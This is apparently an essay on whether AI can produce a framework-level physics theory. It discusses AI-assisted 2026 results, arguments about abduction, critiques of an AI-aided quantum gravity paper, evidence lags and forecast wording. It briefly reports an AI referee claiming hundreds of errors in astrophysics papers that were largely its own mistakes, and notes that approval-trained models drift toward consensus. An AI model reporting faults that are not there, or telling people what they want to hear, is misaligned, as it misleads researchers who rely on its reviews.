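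*A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) solved it for a class of theories that includes the Standard Model. The method reconstructs a smooth field from the values on the original grid, samples it on successively finer grids, and compares the particle states allowed at each step. Nathaniel Craig, who is a physicist at both the University of California, Santa Barbara, and OpenAI, gives an unusually specific account of who did what. He proposed extending Lüscher's result through successive refinements. The strategy then went through several rounds with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts before they reached what he calls an "Astra-led proof". Craig and his colleagues proposed tests of the method, and Astra carried them out.

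Lean accepted the formal version of the main construction, but Craig warns that physics arguments can go wrong in many ways besides a faulty deduction. He therefore also built a two-dimensional version, where he could check the results against direct calculations, and reached an equivalent answer by a second route. In November, the physicist Edward Witten credited Craig with "several new ideas" and described a variant of the construction (Witten 2026, *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*). Stephen Hsu had independently proposed the same variant, and Witten notes a number of similar earlier proposals.

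It isn't clear which of the new ideas were Astra's. They clarify a theory that physicists completed in the 1970s but don't replace its concepts, and Craig says the theory still lacks a definition in continuous space-time. Chandrasekaran's quantum gravity paper, which also acknowledged Astra, was an attempt at a new theory, but it quickly met serious objections.

### Why Zahavy thinks language models can't jump

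In January 2026, before most of these results, Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that language models are "structurally incapable" of inventing a theory like general relativity. He uses a distinction from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Induction finds a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction starts with a surprising result and guesses a cause or a new rule that would explain it. Zahavy's argument then has four steps:

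1. Very few data pointed to general relativity. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost no error in Newton's theory, so induction can't explain the discovery.
2. Deduction can't explain it either, because a theory's axioms are where deduction starts.
3. Einstein must therefore have used abduction. In particular, he imagined what a person would feel in a falling or accelerating box, and concluded that gravity and acceleration were the same phenomenon.
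4. Language models learn from words about physical things without any experience of the things themselves, so they can't make this kind of jump.

The claim about data is accurate for gravity, but prediction error isn't the only sign that a theory needs replacing. Newton's gravity acts instantly, which contradicts special relativity, and a reader can notice this without new measurements. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could find such clashes in the literature, much as it finds bugs in code. He also thinks it could propose a field theory of gravity by imitating Maxwell's equations, which he classes as deduction. That stretches the word, since Maxwell's equations don't imply that gravity resembles electromagnetism. A system that could choose the analogy for itself would already be forming hypotheses. Data also wasn't scarce for quantum mechanics.

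Neither people nor AI systems can deduce axioms. People guess them, then use deduction to find out which guesses fail, and an AI system can do the same on a much larger scale. Zahavy himself suggests that trying different subsets of Einstein's assumptions could have caught his mistake about flat space. With seven listed requirements, there are only 2⁷, or 128, subsets to try. Assumptions that nobody has listed are harder to catch. Einstein, for example, treated a particular choice of coordinates as part of his theory, and for years he didn't see that he could drop it.

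The evidence that physical imagination was essential comes largely from Einstein's recollections. Even if accurate, they describe only one route to one theory. Heisenberg reached matrix mechanics by giving up any picture of electrons moving in orbits, so an inability to imagine physical sensations might not have been a handicap there.

It is also less clear than it was in January that language models can't do abduction. Zahavy says the ARC-AGI benchmark already tests part of it. In the version he describes, a model sees two to five pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the hidden rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. There are too few examples for statistics, and there are no instructions. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score on ARC-AGI-3 as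 99.9%. The software developer Simon Willison notes that the model used OpenAI's own supporting software, which lets it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. With the benchmark's default software, it scored 62.7%.

Both scores are far too high for a system that can't form hypotheses from a few examples. Zahavy could reply, as he said at the time, that the benchmark leaves out the imagined physical experience. But an AI agent can write and run physical simulations, and some of the problems in *TheoPhysEval* require this. An agent could easily simulate Einstein's box using only Newton's laws, and would find that objects released in a box accelerating through empty space drop to the floor exactly as they would on Earth. Einstein's achievement was to treat this result as a principle when everyone else saw a coincidence, and nobody has shown that doing so requires a body.

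As a remedy, Zahavy recommends "world models" such as DeepMind's Genie, which generate an environment where an agent can act and see the consequences. An agent could then cut the elevator's cable instead of only reading about it. If this would work, the limit he describes applies only to AI systems that can't experiment this way, and a forecaster needs to estimate how long it will take to build ones that can.

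### Are there new concepts in the AI proofs?

Zahavy thinks mathematics also requires jumps, though its thought experiments take place in an abstract setting. The mathematical results of 2026 are therefore a fair test of part of his argument.

The unit distance result looks a lot like one step in the history of general relativity. OpenAI's model identified existing number theory as the right tool for a problem about points in a plane, much as Grossmann had identified Riemann's mathematics as the right one for gravity. This is evidence that AI can make an important kind of connection without help. But general relativity also changed what physicists meant by gravity, space and time, while the disproof didn't change the meaning of points or distances.

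Shalyt and colleagues discuss another case, the counterexample that Anthropic's model Fable found to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The construction was opaque until people took it apart and generalised it in geometric terms they could understand. The AI system's discovery led to a new understanding, but it was people who worked out that understanding.

The Riemann proof could turn out to contain much more. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Either the proof contains one of these or the expectation was wrong. The proof ran to more than 250,000 pages (Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*), and Williams reports that it is so long and rough that nobody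 can yet tell whether it holds ideas useful elsewhere.

Even a proof full of new concepts might not mean that AI is close to inventing new concepts in physics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). A new framework for physics is hard to test when its inventor most needs encouragement. With Lean, Einstein could have checked in 1913 whether his draft theory's equations followed from his assumptions, but not whether he should give up one of those assumptions.

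Shalyt and colleagues make the same point about Lean in general, since Lean proves that conclusions follow from fixed axioms. They propose a "reverse" version that would treat axioms as provisional. An AI system would suggest a symmetry or principle, derive its consequences with algebra software, compare them with data and known constraints, and revise the principle when they conflict. Physicists already have parts of this, such as programs that start from the behaviour a theory should have at low energies and search for high-energy theories that would produce it. But these searches stay within quantum field theory, so they are more likely to find new laws than a new framework.

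### From explicit laws to prediction

Shalyt and colleagues have a different reason for doubting that AI is on course for a great theory. They think physics has developed, very roughly, in three stages. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles without any mathematical law. Kepler, and Planck in his early work, found formulas that fitted the data. Newton, Maxwell, Einstein and the founders of quantum mechanics discovered principles from which physicists could derive such formulas.

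They see the most visible AI contributions moving away from explicit laws and toward prediction. Early programs such as BACON searched for equations. More recent successes, such as AlphaFold for proteins and Google DeepMind's GraphCast for weather, predict very accurately without stating a law. If this continued, AI might become extraordinarily good at prediction without ever proposing a serious theory of quantum gravity.

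Part of the explanation is the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods using massive computation and data often beat methods that build in human theories. Shalyt and colleagues think this lesson favours prediction where data are plentiful, but that new frameworks often begin where data are scarce or misunderstood. They also cite the philosopher Mario Bunge, who argued that a theory relating only inputs to outputs has no inner workings to question. When an AI system of this kind fails, its developers simply retrain it. Astronomers could have treated Mercury's orbit the same way, by adding a correction to their tables without asking what was wrong with Newton's theory of gravity.

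This is a good argument against expecting a better AlphaFold to produce the next general relativity, but it is much weaker as a prediction about AI as a whole. Shalyt and colleagues say that the trend isn't a law and that it reflects human incentives. Biologists wanted protein structures, so DeepMind built a system that supplied them. The trend also depends on which systems one counts. Craig's construction and von Hippel's very long particle calculation are explicit mathematics, and both came from language models in autumn 2026. Shalyt and colleagues had already listed formulas from language models among the new laws in their table.

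But their worry about understanding persists in another form. The Riemann proof is fully explicit, but so far nobody can explain it. Jeannot compares such results to a chess program's moves, which grandmasters trust because the program wins, even when they can't say why a move is good. He fears that AI systems will produce theories that predict correctly but that people can't extend or criticise. Physicists might then have a new framework and fail to recognise it.

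Shalyt and colleagues think the missing skill is judging which of many new ideas is worth years of work. Scientists rarely write down how they make this judgement, so models have little to learn it from. Developers also train models to give answers that people approve of, which makes their answers more likely to follow the consensus. A model that always deferred to experts who disagreed with it would have quickly abandoned the idea of light quanta.

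Chandra and colleagues' impressions of poor taste in problems support this. Stubbornness kept Einstein working on gravity, but it also kept him attached to his failed draft theory. Developers could easily make a model persistent, but it is much harder to train one to judge which ideas are worth persisting with, because it may take decades to find out whether a bold theory is right.

### What a year without a new theory shows

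Shalyt and colleagues' table still has no AI example of a new framework, but this is weak evidence of a structural limit because such theories are so rare. At the historical rate of about 0.02 a year, the chance of seeing none in a given year is 98%. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI can't produce such theories at all and that it has already raised the rate to 0.2 a year. Even at the higher rate, there is an 82% chance of seeing none in a given year, so a year without one should raise their probability that AI can't produce such theories only from 50% to 55%.

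An argument for a structural limit would have to show that some necessary step is impossible for a whole class of systems, however they are trained. Zahavy instead cites particular models' failures, including in arithmetic and in the orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues. Later researchers got much better results on orbits by changing the assumptions built into the model, so at least that failure wasn't structural.

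AI went from solving school olympiad problems to proving the Riemann hypothesis in about two years, but this doesn't guarantee that it will soon choose new concepts for physics. Williams suggests that AI's ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. The agents in Chandra and colleagues' study fit that suggestion fairly well, since they calculate almost perfectly but reportedly choose dull problems.

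### General relativity from a falling apple

These arguments draw on an older dispute about how much evidence a very strong reasoner would need. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky imagined people receiving a few images from another universe and working out its physics from them. He claimed that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. He thought even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently.

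In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a 2023 reply, the pseudonymous physicist and blogger titotal argued that it couldn't, because the frames don't contain the necessary information. Countless laws would produce the same images, and most of the simple ones look nothing like general relativity.

A calculation shows how little the apple reveals. Three frames give three heights, from which one can work out a single acceleration. At 30 frames a second, the distance the apple falls between the second and third frames is about 1.1 centimetres more than between the first and second. General relativity's corrections to Newton at the Earth's surface are of the order of

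GM / (rc²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

where M and r are the Earth's mass and radius. This changes the 1.1 centimetres by less than a tenth of the width of an atom, while one pixel of the image might cover a millimetre. Bayes' rule says how the frames should affect the odds between the two theories:

odds after the frames = odds before × P(frames | Einstein) / P(frames | Newton)

The frames are practically equally probable under both theories, so the last fraction is almost exactly 1. They therefore can't noticeably shift the odds towards Einstein's theory, however intelligent the observer is.

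Yudkowsky's claim could still be true despite this, because he said only that the superintelligence would consider the theory. An ideal reasoner might consider every possible law and give simpler ones more weight, in which case general relativity would be among its candidates before it saw anything through the webcam. But if it took 1,000 binary digits to write the theory down, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, strings of that length, and no physical computer could go through them all. A real system would need a way to reach the promising theories first, which is the skill that Shalyt and colleagues find missing.

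titotal therefore has the better of the argument about the apple, but this says little about what AI could do with the evidence that physicists actually have. The evidence available in 1911 was enough for Einstein. Today's models have far more data than he did. What matters is whether any of it favours one possible new theory over another. Most physicists expect the effects of quantum gravity to become strong only at energies nearly a million billion times those of the largest particle collider. If two candidate theories differ only there, today's measurements can't separate them any better than three frames of an apple can separate Einstein from Newton.

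## How would anyone know that a new theory was right?

A mathematician whose proof passes a checker such as Lean can be confident that the theorem is true. A physicist can't get the same assurance, because a theory can be free of contradictions and still not describe our universe. Nordström's theory of gravity, for example, seemed consistent but predicted a shift in Mercury's orbit in the opposite direction to the one observed. Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, argues that an AI system might write down a better candidate for quantum gravity than string theory or loop quantum gravity, but physicists would still lack the evidence to choose among them.

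### How long the evidence took

General relativity had some evidence from the start, because it explained why Mercury's perihelion advances 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newtonian theory predicts. Farmer calls this a postdiction, because astronomers had known the number for decades. Einstein's new prediction was that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the Newtonian estimate. To test it, astronomers had to photograph stars near the Sun during a total eclipse and compare their positions with those in photographs of the same stars taken at night.

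Two British expeditions measured the bending of starlight on 29 May 1919. At Sobral in Brazil, the better of two telescopes gave 1.98 seconds of arc, with a probable error of 0.12 (the true error has an even chance of being larger). On the island of Príncipe, Arthur Eddington observed through cloud and got 1.61, with a probable error of 0.30. The Príncipe figure was only about four times as probable under Einstein's theory as under the Newtonian value of 0.87, but the Sobral figure was much stronger evidence against the Newtonian value. The second telescope at Sobral, which produced blurred images, gave 0.93. The astronomers largely disregarded that result, and some later writers accused them of favouring Einstein. When other astronomers remeasured the plates from that telescope in 1979, they got about 1.55, so the original team was probably right to distrust the lower figure.

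More precise tests took decades. In the 1970s radio astronomers, who don't need an eclipse, confirmed the bending to about 1%, and they have since reached a few hundredths of 1%. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but in 1936 he briefly convinced himself that they didn't exist, so even a theory's inventor can be wrong about what it implies. The LIGO detectors in the United States first recorded one on 14 September 2015. The wave changed the length of their four-kilometre arms by about four billionths of a billionth of a metre.

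Quantum mechanics was confirmed faster because physicists already had the spectra. By the end of January 1926, six months after Heisenberg submitted his paper, Pauli and Schrödinger had each derived hydrogen's energy levels. Bohr's 1913 theory had already given the same levels, so helium was a better test. The old quantum theory's value for the energy needed to remove one of helium's two electrons was off by more than a tenth. In 1929 Egil Hylleraas calculated this energy with the new theory and closely matched the measured value. This test required a new calculation but no new instrument, and AI could make the wait for such calculations much shorter.

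Physicists waited much longer to test entanglement, in which measurements on distant particles have linked results. In 1935, Einstein and two colleagues drew attention to it as a reason to think that quantum mechanics was incomplete. In 1964, John Bell worked out how an experiment could rule out the sort of explanation Einstein wanted, and the first such experiment followed in 1972.

Physicists needed 48 years to find the Higgs boson, even though it is a single particle within the Standard Model and not a new framework. Several of them proposed the underlying mechanism in 1964, but the theory didn't fix the particle's mass, so experimenters had to search a wide range. They announced its discovery at the Large Hadron Collider in 2012.

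String theory, proposed as a theory of gravity in 1974, has had no decisive test. It describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, usually far too small for any collider to detect. It also seems to allow an enormous number of possible worlds with different low-energy physics. Many versions include extra particles that the collider might have found, but theorists can explain their absence by assuming the particles are heavier.

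| Prediction or theory | Proposed | First strong evidence | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlight bends by 1.75 seconds of arc | 1915 | 1919 | 4 years |
| Gravitational waves | 1916 | 2015, by direct detection | 99 years |
| Quantum mechanics, tested on helium's energy | 1925 | 1929 | 4 years |
| Entanglement | 1935 | 1972 | 37 years |
| Higgs boson | 1964 | 2012 | 48 years |
| String theory as a theory of gravity | 1974 | None | 52 years so far |

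The lag between proposing a theory and confirming it depends mostly on whether a suitable instrument exists, so it is a poor measure of how good the theory is. An AI system could produce a correct theory in an afternoon and physicists might still need half a century to confirm it, which is a serious problem for anyone writing a forecast question.

### The energy gap

Quantum gravity is an especially bad case. Physicists estimate the energy at which it should matter by combining Planck's constant h, the speed of light c and Newton's constant G. Apart from numerical factors, only one combination gives an energy:

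E = √(hc⁵ / 2πG) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV

One GeV, or a billion electronvolts, is roughly the energy in a proton's mass. The Large Hadron Collider reaches 13,600 GeV, and the Planck energy is about 9 × 10¹⁴ times higher. The collider's ring is 27 kilometres around, but a ring with the same magnets would have to be about 2,500 light years around to reach the Planck energy. At the collider's energies, the effects of quantum gravity are typically about the square of the collider's energy divided by the Planck energy, or about one part in 10³⁰.

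Astronomers can sometimes test a theory without reaching such energies, because tiny effects add up over long distances. In some proposals, light of energy E travels slower than c by a fraction of about E divided by the Planck energy. A photon of 31 GeV from a burst more than seven billion light years away should then arrive about a second late. In 2009 NASA's Fermi telescope detected such a photon less than a second after the burst began, and later bursts set much stricter limits. These results are strong evidence against theories that predict a delay of this size, but many candidates for quantum gravity predict no delay.

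Physicists have also proposed laboratory tests of whether gravity can entangle two very small masses. A positive result would be evidence that gravity is quantum, though it wouldn't show which quantum theory is correct. It would also count against Jonathan Oppenheim's theory, which keeps gravity classical.

### What Chandrasekaran proposed

Venkatesa Chandrasekaran's paper of November 2026 is a good example of how physicists judge a theory when they can't test it. Chandrasekaran works with a region called a causal diamond instead of describing all of space at one instant. A causal diamond is defined by two events, the second of which a signal from the first could reach. It contains every point in space and time that a signal could pass through on its way from the first event to the second. Its boundary is made of two light cones, one formed by a flash of light spreading out from the first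 event and the other by light converging on the second. The cones meet at a surface called the corner.

Light cones simplify the mathematics. The geometry of space at one instant must satisfy equations called constraints, which are hard to solve. On a light cone, the constraints become ordinary differential equations along each ray, which physicists can solve exactly. That leaves two free functions along the rays, one for each way a gravitational wave can stretch space, plus some data at the corner. Chandrasekaran quantizes these quantities as Born and Jordan did position and momentum, by making the order of multiplication matter. He then joins neighbouring diamonds by summing over all the quantum states of their shared boundary.

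Parts of this approach were already in print. *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces* (Ciambelli and Klinger, July 2026) builds a quantum description of gravity on a pair of intersecting surfaces of this kind. That description is perturbative, meaning that it relies on small corrections to a known starting point. Chandrasekaran claims to avoid that restriction and offers three main checks.

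His first check concerns the infinities that appear when physicists expand a quantum theory of gravity in powers of G. He considers two gravitons, the quanta of gravity, that appear and vanish on a light cone. Expanding in G first gives an infinite answer, but he gets a finite one by summing over all the states before expanding. A simple integral shows how that can happen. For any positive number g,

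∫₁^∞ dx / [x(1 + gx)] = ln(1 + 1/g)

This is finite, but if one expands in powers of g before integrating, the first term is the integral of 1/x, which is infinite. So an infinity can come from the approximation rather than the theory, although this doesn't show that gravity's infinities do.

The second check is the entropy of a black hole. If A is the area of its surface in units of the Planck length squared, Chandrasekaran finds for a large, non-rotating black hole of fixed mass

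S ≈ A/4 + (106/45) ln(A/4)

The first term is the standard formula that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found in the 1970s. The second is a small quantum correction, and the physicist Ashoke Sen had already obtained the same 106/45 by a different method. Nobody has measured even the first term, which is about 10⁷⁷ for a black hole with the Sun's mass, while the second is only about 420.

The agreement with Sen is therefore between two calculations, and doesn't directly involve an observation. Sen's result had also been in print since 2012, so Chandrasekaran knew what answer he needed. If his derivation had given a different fraction, he would presumably have looked for a mistake and tried again. Physicists working without AI do this too, but it makes agreement with a known number weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

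In the third check, he recovers Einstein's equations at low energies, along with their first quantum correction. The theory covers only empty space-time, so it includes no matter and no forces other than gravity. Faisal (2026) writes in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* that the theory offers no experimental test.

In the acknowledgements, Chandrasekaran writes that he developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens. OpenAI, where he also works, provided the computing. He doesn't specify which steps came from the model.

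### What the critics found

Oppenheim calls it a serious physicist's paper and thinks that the classical part looks sound. His general objection is that turning a classical theory into a quantum one doesn't give a unique result. With position q and momentum p, for example, the expressions

qp²q and ½(q²p² + p²q²)

are equal in classical physics but differ by (h/2π)² in quantum mechanics. For an atom, experiments can show which version is correct, but for gravity no such experiment is available. Chandrasekaran also solves the constraints before making the theory quantum. Oppenheim expects that doing these steps in the other order would give a different theory, and notes that the paper doesn't check.

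His three quick tests, on entropy, symmetry and the classical limit, don't weigh equally against the paper. String theorists first counted the microscopic states of certain idealised black holes in 1996. Chandrasekaran instead gets the main term, A/4, by mathematically converting a change of velocity at the black hole's surface into a rotation, so Oppenheim is right that it doesn't come from a count. He also argues that the proof that a diamond has a finite number of independent states is circular, because it assumes that a certain sum over those states is finite.

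Chandrasekaran would probably dispute the objection that he merely assumes the symmetry, because he argues in an appendix that his version of gravity satisfies a set of axioms for quantum gravity. The operator Oppenheim finds missing from the classical limit is the Hamiltonian, which determines how the system changes with time. This would be a serious gap, but a theory with such a gap is unfinished and not necessarily wrong. By Oppenheim's own account, the classical limit has also long been the main open problem for loop quantum gravity, the best-developed theory of this general type.

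Oppenheim's Claude agents checked the paper against their list of 21 known obstacles and concluded that it solves one by a standard trick, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. A person can fairly easily verify the last group by searching the paper, but deciding whether an author has legitimately avoided a problem or merely assumed it away takes more judgement. The counts also shouldn't be treated as a score, because one fatal obstacle matters more than twenty minor ones. It would help to know how the same agents would mark string theory or Oppenheim's own theory.

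AI referees can also find faults that aren't there. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines a claim that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Only 659 papers were checked in detail, so this would be more than one major error per paper. Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, looked at some of the cases he knew. The first supposed error was a statement that a paper's simulations matched observations, which was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it. Durrett concludes that many of the supposed errors were the AI's mistakes. Oppenheim's main objections don't depend entirely on his agents, since he knows this subject well.

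Geoff Penington, a quantum gravity researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a different problem. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, he found nothing in the basic construction that wouldn't work equally well for a certain kind of scalar theory, in which a field has one number at each point. Such a theory has the same trouble with infinities as gravity, and he says it doesn't exist as a quantum theory of continuous space-time. If Chandrasekaran's method also appears to succeed for that theory, its apparent success with gravity is little evidence that it works. This may be the most useful objection, because physicists can investigate it without first agreeing on what quantum gravity should look like. Chandrasekaran thanks Penington in the paper for discussions or comments, but Penington clearly wasn't endorsing the work.

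Some objections have answers. In *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), the physics blogger atdotde asks how one can define a causal diamond before knowing the geometry, since the geometry determines where light goes. Claude, drawing on the paper, told the blogger that each possible geometry has its own light cones and that the theory also treats the position of the boundary as a variable. The blogger still concluded that important issues remained.

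Other reactions ranged from dismissive to mildly positive. 张 reports that the mathematician Peter Woit saw no substantial progress, while Farmer thought that some of the ideas overlapped with earlier work and found no new testable predictions. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri thought the paper made some progress without solving the problem, but doubted that a similar paper would have attracted so much attention before AI. The headline of Campos Ortiz (2026), *Jonathan Oppenheim, experto en gravedad cuántica, advierte sobre el supuesto avance*, a Spanish news report of 6 December, quotes Oppenheim calling the claimed breakthrough false.

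These critics mostly object that Chandrasekaran hasn't established that there is a well-defined theory to test. They haven't shown that his proposal conflicts with observations. Oppenheim (2026), *Postquantum gravity*, an earlier post about his own theory's problems, says that researchers rarely discuss their approaches' weaknesses in public because funding is at stake. Oppenheim wants each group to publish a list of its obstacles. That would make it much easier to judge the next candidate theory, whether or not AI helped to write it.

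### Judging a theory before an experiment

Before anyone tests a new theory, physicists can check whether it reproduces the successful results of older theories in the right limits, is consistent, predicts new numbers that someone could measure, and is economical, meaning that it explains more facts than it has adjustable parts.

Mercury's orbit shows why economy matters. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens slightly faster than Newton thought, as 1/r²⁺ᵈ, where d is a very small number. In radians per orbit, the resulting shift of Mercury's closest point is approximately

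Hall: πd  Einstein: 6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

Here M is the Sun's mass, a is the orbit's average radius and e measures how far the orbit is from a circle. Hall could match Mercury's shift by choosing d = 0.00000016, but a different d would have matched almost any other small shift. Einstein's formula has nothing to adjust, because astronomers had already measured every quantity in it. Hall's law would also have shifted the Moon's orbit by about 140 seconds of arc per century, and by 1903 Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled this out.

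The table applies the four criteria to general relativity when Einstein completed it, and to Chandrasekaran's proposal.

| Criterion | General relativity, November 1915 | Chandrasekaran's proposal, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known limits | Met: Newton's law for weak fields and slow bodies, and special relativity without gravity | Claims to recover Einstein's equations, but Oppenheim disputes the argument |
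| Consistency | Partly shown: the equations were compatible with conservation of energy and momentum | In dispute |
| New testable numbers | Met: starlight bends by 1.75 seconds of arc | None so far |
| Economy | Met: no new constant to adjust | No obvious new constant, but several choices in how to make the theory quantum |

General relativity would not have passed the strictest test of consistency in 1915. Yvonne Choquet-Bruhat proved only in 1952 that Einstein's equations have well-behaved solutions for a broad range of starting conditions, at least for a short time. A committee that insisted on such a proof would have rejected the theory for 37 years. But Einstein had written down definite equations that physicists could use to calculate an orbit. Oppenheim complains that Chandrasekaran's theory still lacks some of the equivalent parts.

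The criteria can also favour a false theory. Nordström's theory of gravity had the right Newtonian limit, seemed consistent, added no adjustable constant and made a new prediction, that gravity doesn't bend starlight. Without the existing data on Mercury's orbit, physicists in 1914 would have had little reason beyond taste to reject it.

A theory of quantum gravity would need to explain some existing measurement that current theories can't, as general relativity did with Mercury's orbit. The Standard Model offers candidates. It contains about 19 numbers, such as particle masses and the strengths of forces, that physicists have to measure because they can't derive them. A new theory that gave several of these accurately, with no adjustable parameters, would have strong evidence immediately, without a new collider.

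Someone can find a formula for a known number by searching, even if the theory behind it is wrong. Eddington, who had helped to confirm general relativity, later tried to derive a number that describes the strength of electromagnetism. He first argued that its inverse must be exactly 136, and when measurements came closer to 137, he found an argument for 137. An AI system could make the same mistake on a much larger scale. If it tries a million unrelated formulas, one of them will probably match any given number to about six digits by chance. Judges would need to know how many formulas the system had tried, or require it to get other numbers right with the same theory.

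### A theory that people can't follow

It would be harder to know whether a theory was right if an AI system produced one that predicted well but that people couldn't follow. Where measurements are possible, physicists could still test it by sealing the system's predictions before an experiment and then comparing them with the results. After enough successes they would have good reason to rely on the theory. Similarly, nearly all physicists trust the predictions of quantum mechanics, although they disagree about what the wave function represents. But people can do the calculations of quantum mechanics themselves. They would have to rely on the AI system to work out what its theory predicts, and they might not discover where the predictions stop being reliable until one failed.

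For quantum gravity, sealed predictions would be of little use unless the theory also predicted something measurable at ordinary energies. Otherwise the only evidence would be the argument itself, so someone would have to understand it. Chandrasekaran's paper is short enough for that, at 83 pages, but the work behind it took 400 million tokens, or roughly 300 million words. Reading them at 300 words a minute, ten hours a day, would take more than four years. Much of that text is presumably the model rereading the same material, so there is less new reasoning than the total suggests.

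A second AI system can check the first, as Claude did here, but both have learned from much of the same literature and may share its mistakes. Physicists could reasonably ask for derivations of the theory's known limits that are short enough to check by hand. In 1915 an astronomer who didn't understand curved space-time could put the figures for Mercury's orbit into Einstein's formula and get the unexplained part of its precession, 43 seconds of arc per century.

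## How can a prediction be written so that it can be checked?

Physicists can go fifty years without settling whether a theory is correct, as they have with string theory, but a forecast has to be judged on a stated date. Few long-range predictions include a rule for judging them. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy notes that past long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score, and that even a precise one is difficult to check if the information needed is secret, hard to find or untrustworthy.

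*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes a "clairvoyance test" for forecasting questions. Someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking its author what it means. The prediction "AI will produce a theory comparable to general relativity by 2035" is too imprecise to pass, because a clairvoyant would have to ask what almost every word means.

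### Where fair judges could disagree

Suppose that in 2034 a physicist and an AI system publish a theory in which space and time arise from something simpler. The theory reproduces every tested result of general relativity and gives the correct mass of the electron without adjustable parameters, but nobody has tested its new predictions. Two well-informed, impartial judges could disagree about whether AI had produced a theory like general relativity.

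Two judges might first disagree about what "AI" means in the prediction. One might count any theory that an AI system did much of the work on, while the other might count only a theory that a system reached without a physicist guiding it.

The word "produce" is also loose. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, the question *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* would have counted an AI that merely wrote out a human's proof on request. Another Manifold question required only that OpenAI researchers release a document that "claims to prove" the hypothesis before anyone had released a valid proof. Read literally, that includes a mistaken proof, although a later clause allows a delay if the proof's validity is uncertain.

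"Comparable to general relativity" could refer to how much a theory changes concepts, how important it is for the rest of physics, or how strong the evidence for it is. The imaginary theory of 2034 does well on the first measure, but its importance might not be clear for decades. "By 2035" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, and the judges would also have to decide whether physicists must accept the theory by then or whether publication is enough.

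### One gold medal, three questions

Forecasters ran into this problem with the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of its six problems, scoring 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). The IMO's own graders marked Google's answers. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's answers and announced the result itself. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* calls both medals unofficial.

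Three forecasting sites had asked about an AI gold medal, and their rules gave different results:

- Manifold's question resolved to yes.
- Polymarket, where people bet real money, asked whether "any AI" would get a gold medal by the end of 2025. But its rules named two separate competitions for AI systems as the sources that had to confirm this. In the trades listed on Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a "Yes" share that would pay a dollar sold for about a tenth of a cent, so traders were almost certain that the official answer would be no.
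- Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) required an open-source system, and was still open in August 2025.

Someone who had correctly predicted what AI would do could still have lost money on the Polymarket question, because its title described a different event from the one its sources certified.

The test conditions were also open to dispute. Terence Tao pointed out that a team of students would do far better if its leader rewrote the questions, let the students work together, submitted only their best answers, or quietly withdrew when they had none. He declined to comment on a company's self-reported results unless it had disclosed its method before the contest. The same objection would apply if a company announced a theory of physics without mentioning thousands of failed attempts.

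### Rewriting the prediction

The **rank of the theory** is the hardest part to define. Judges will be more consistent if the rule lists the basic concepts that a framework-level theory could replace, such as smooth space-time or the wave function. But a list written in 1900 might have included the ether and left out the assumption that all observers agree on which events are simultaneous, so judges should be able to add concepts if they give written reasons. Many speculative theories already give up smooth space-time, so the rule must also require a candidate to reproduce the old theory's successful results.

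A workable standard for the **AI's share** of the work is that the AI system must have stated the central new idea before any person working with it did. "Without human help" is too strict, since people build the system and usually give it a subject, and "with AI assistance" is too weak, because it would soon cover nearly every paper in physics.

The **standard of evidence** could be that the theory either derives a measured number that accepted theories can't, with nothing adjusted to fit, or makes a new prediction that an experiment confirms. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only at "five sigma", when the result differs from the old theory's prediction by at least five times the standard error. Random error alone would produce such a large deviation in a given direction about once in 3.5 million tries. In 1919, the measurement of the bending of starlight from the better telescope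 at Sobral differed from the Newtonian value by about six sigma, enough to reject it by this standard, but the Príncipe measurement differed by less than two. If the rule had required five sigma from two independent teams, general relativity would probably not have met it until the eclipse of 1922.

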